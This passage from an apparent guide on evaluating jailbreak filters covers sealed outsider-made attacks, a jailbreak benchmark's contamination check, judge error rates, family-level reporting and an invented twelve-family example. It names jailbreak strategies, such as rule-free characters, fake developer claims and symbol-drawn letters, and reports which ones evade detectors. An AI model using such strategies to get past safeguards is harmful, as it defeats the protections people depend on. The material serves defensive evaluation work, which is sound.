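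People outside the development team should create the sealed attacks, and do so independently, because developers tend to think of attacks they have already defended against. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* tested a diagnostic model by leaving out one hospital at a time, and its average AUC fell from 0.770 to 0.684. But all seven hospitals are in one Chinese province and follow the same laboratory procedures, so the study calls its test only "quasi-external". An outside team that starts from the developers' list of templates would also be only partly independent.

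The last step is to have people, or programs that learn from each failure, attack the finished defence. Arp and colleagues found at least partly inadequate assumptions about attackers in more than half of the papers they reviewed, and they recommend assuming an attacker who targets the system specifically and, where possible, knows how it works. Fomin treats tests on unfamiliar data and adaptive attacks as complementary. Stored attacks come first because they are cheap and can eliminate weak candidates before anyone pays for human testing. The report on the live attack should include how many people took part, how long they worked, what they knew about the defence and how often they succeeded.

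### When a tested model helped to make the attacks

A test puts a language model at an unfair disadvantage if the attacks were optimised against that model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes how MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tries to prevent this.

The benchmark, published in October 2026, gives eight language models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% with the jailbreaks. The developers chose the settings for each jailbreak on about 15 other requests, which do not count towards the results. They keep the attacks secret so companies cannot train their models on them. Under the rules, a model cannot be tested if it helped write the attacks, choose their settings or judge the answers.

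After collecting the answers, Maple and colleagues found that one jailbreak had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and that a compressed version of that model was among the eight under test. They kept both the jailbreak and the model, and calculated how much the overlap could affect the model's score. The score covers eleven attacks of about equal weight. If R is the share of unsafe answers, removing one attack can lower R by at most (1 − R)/10, which happens if that attack always succeeded. For R = 40%, the maximum is six percentage points. The largest possible change would not have altered the model's grade.

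This limit applies only to the prompts that Qwen helped to write. The developers also compared each attack's settings on three models, including Qwen, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. That may have made all eleven attacks more effective against Qwen, and removing one attack would not correct for it.

In the next version, MLCommons will check the candidates against a list of all generator and judge models before testing begins. The check will exclude only exact matches, so closely related models can still take part. In the current version, the developers compared settings on Gemma 2 and then tested two later Gemma models.

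The benchmark also shows why a team should check its automatic judge on the test data itself. On 859 answers with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of answers. It flagged only 18.7% of the benchmark's answers to jailbreaks, so its error rates there must have been different.

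### Reporting the results

The most useful result is each family's detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, along with the detector's actual false positive rate on the test's benign inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 1% false positives on prompts from real users. The average AUC over the twelve families reached 0.962, but at those thresholds no detector that used a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

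The same can happen in medicine. *Exploratory integrative machine learning analysis of miRNA datasets* tested a cancer classifier on a group of patients left out of training. The AUC was 0.81, but the classifier recognised only 15% of the cancers. Most of the data came from that group, so the remaining training set was very small.

An evaluation should report how its averages are weighted. Suppose a detector catches 95% of 900 attacks from one family and 15% of 100 from another. Its detection rate is 87% if each attack counts equally and 55% if each family does. The 87% describes performance on this mixture of attacks, while the 55% is closer to what a team needs for a claim about families. The evaluation should also report the result for the worst family separately, with its number of examples, since a very low score on five prompts may be due to chance.

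To calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate on new families, the team should resample whole families. If the test has ten families, the team draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and includes every variant of each family drawn. It calculates the average detection rate, repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Tehabsim and colleagues resampled within each family instead, and acknowledge that their intervals do not measure how well a detector generalises to unseen jailbreak strategies.

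Random choices in training can matter as much as the choice of test data. In a repeat of MTK's published set-up with 50 random seeds, the seed in the released code had the best average AUC on three language models and the second best on the fourth. On Mistral, detection of the suffix family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. A team should therefore report several training runs. It should also show monthly scores alongside any summary, such as the area under time.

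### An example with twelve families

In this invented example, a team is building a jailbreak filter from a language model released in December 2025. The team wants to support the claim from the start of this section that the filter catches at least 80% of attacks from new families at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows how the team assigns twelve attack families by date.

| Family | First seen | Use |
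|---|---|---|
| 1. Character without rules | January 2025 | Training |
| 2. False claim to be the developer | February 2025 | Training |
| 3. Request inside a story | April 2025 | Training |
| 4. Answer as computer code | June 2025 | Training |
| 5. Backwards spelling | August 2025 | Training |
| 6. Rare language | September 2025 | Training |
| 7. Long list of fake examples | November 2025 | Tuning |
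| 8. Request spread over several messages | January 2026 | Tuning |
| 9. Fake error message | March 2026 | Test |
| 10. Request hidden in a table | May 2026 | Test |
| 11. Rules of an invented game | July 2026 | Sealed test, made by outsiders |
| 12. Letters drawn with symbols | September 2026 | Sealed test, made by outsiders |

Families 1 and 3 overlap because a story can contain a character without rules. Both are in the training set, so this overlap does not affect the test. All four test families are newer than the language model.

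The team compares two candidates. The first catches 99% of spare variants from the training families but only 62% of attacks from the two tuning families. The second catches 97% and 79% respectively, so the team chooses it. The team then retrains it on all eight older families, sets the threshold for 1% false positives on user prompts from January and February 2026, and makes no further changes.

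It then tests the filter on 200 attacks from each new family, using requests that were not in the earlier data. It also tests the filter on benign prompts and on attacks from older families collected in the same months. The results in the next table are invented too.

| Months in 2026 | New family | New family caught | Older families caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 9. Fake error message | 94% | 98% | 1.0% |
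| May–June | 10. Request hidden in a table | 81% | 98% | 1.1% |
| July–August | 11. Rules of an invented game | 88% | 97% | 1.2% |
| September–October | 12. Letters drawn with symbols | 37% | 96% | 1.5% |

The average for the new families is 75%. Treating the 800 attacks as independent would give a 95% interval of 72% to 78%, while resampling whole families gives 50% to 91%. With only four families, even the wider interval is probably too narrow. A standard t-interval, which accounts for the small number of families, runs from 34% to more than 100%, so the four separate scores are more informative than any interval.

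These results would justify writing, "With a threshold fixed in February 2026, the filter flagged an average of 1.2% of benign prompts between March and October, and caught 94%, 81%, 88% and 37% of attacks from four jailbreak families that were absent from its training and tuning data."

These results do not support the team's original claim of at least 80%. They also do not show that the filter is getting worse at handling new families, because each period has a different family and the last one may simply be harder. Most attacks from one of the four families got through. If the four were independent draws from future families, the 95% confidence interval for the share of families that could do the same would be 0.6% to 81%.

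The team would probably want to add family 12 to the training data, which may fix the problem but create others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples resembling the suffix family to MTK's reference prompts on Llama-3, MTK's detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average on the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The team therefore has to test the new filter on all the older families again. To make another claim about new families, the team also needs attacks from families it has not yet seen, because family 12 is now in the training data and the results for the other three have already influenced its decisions.
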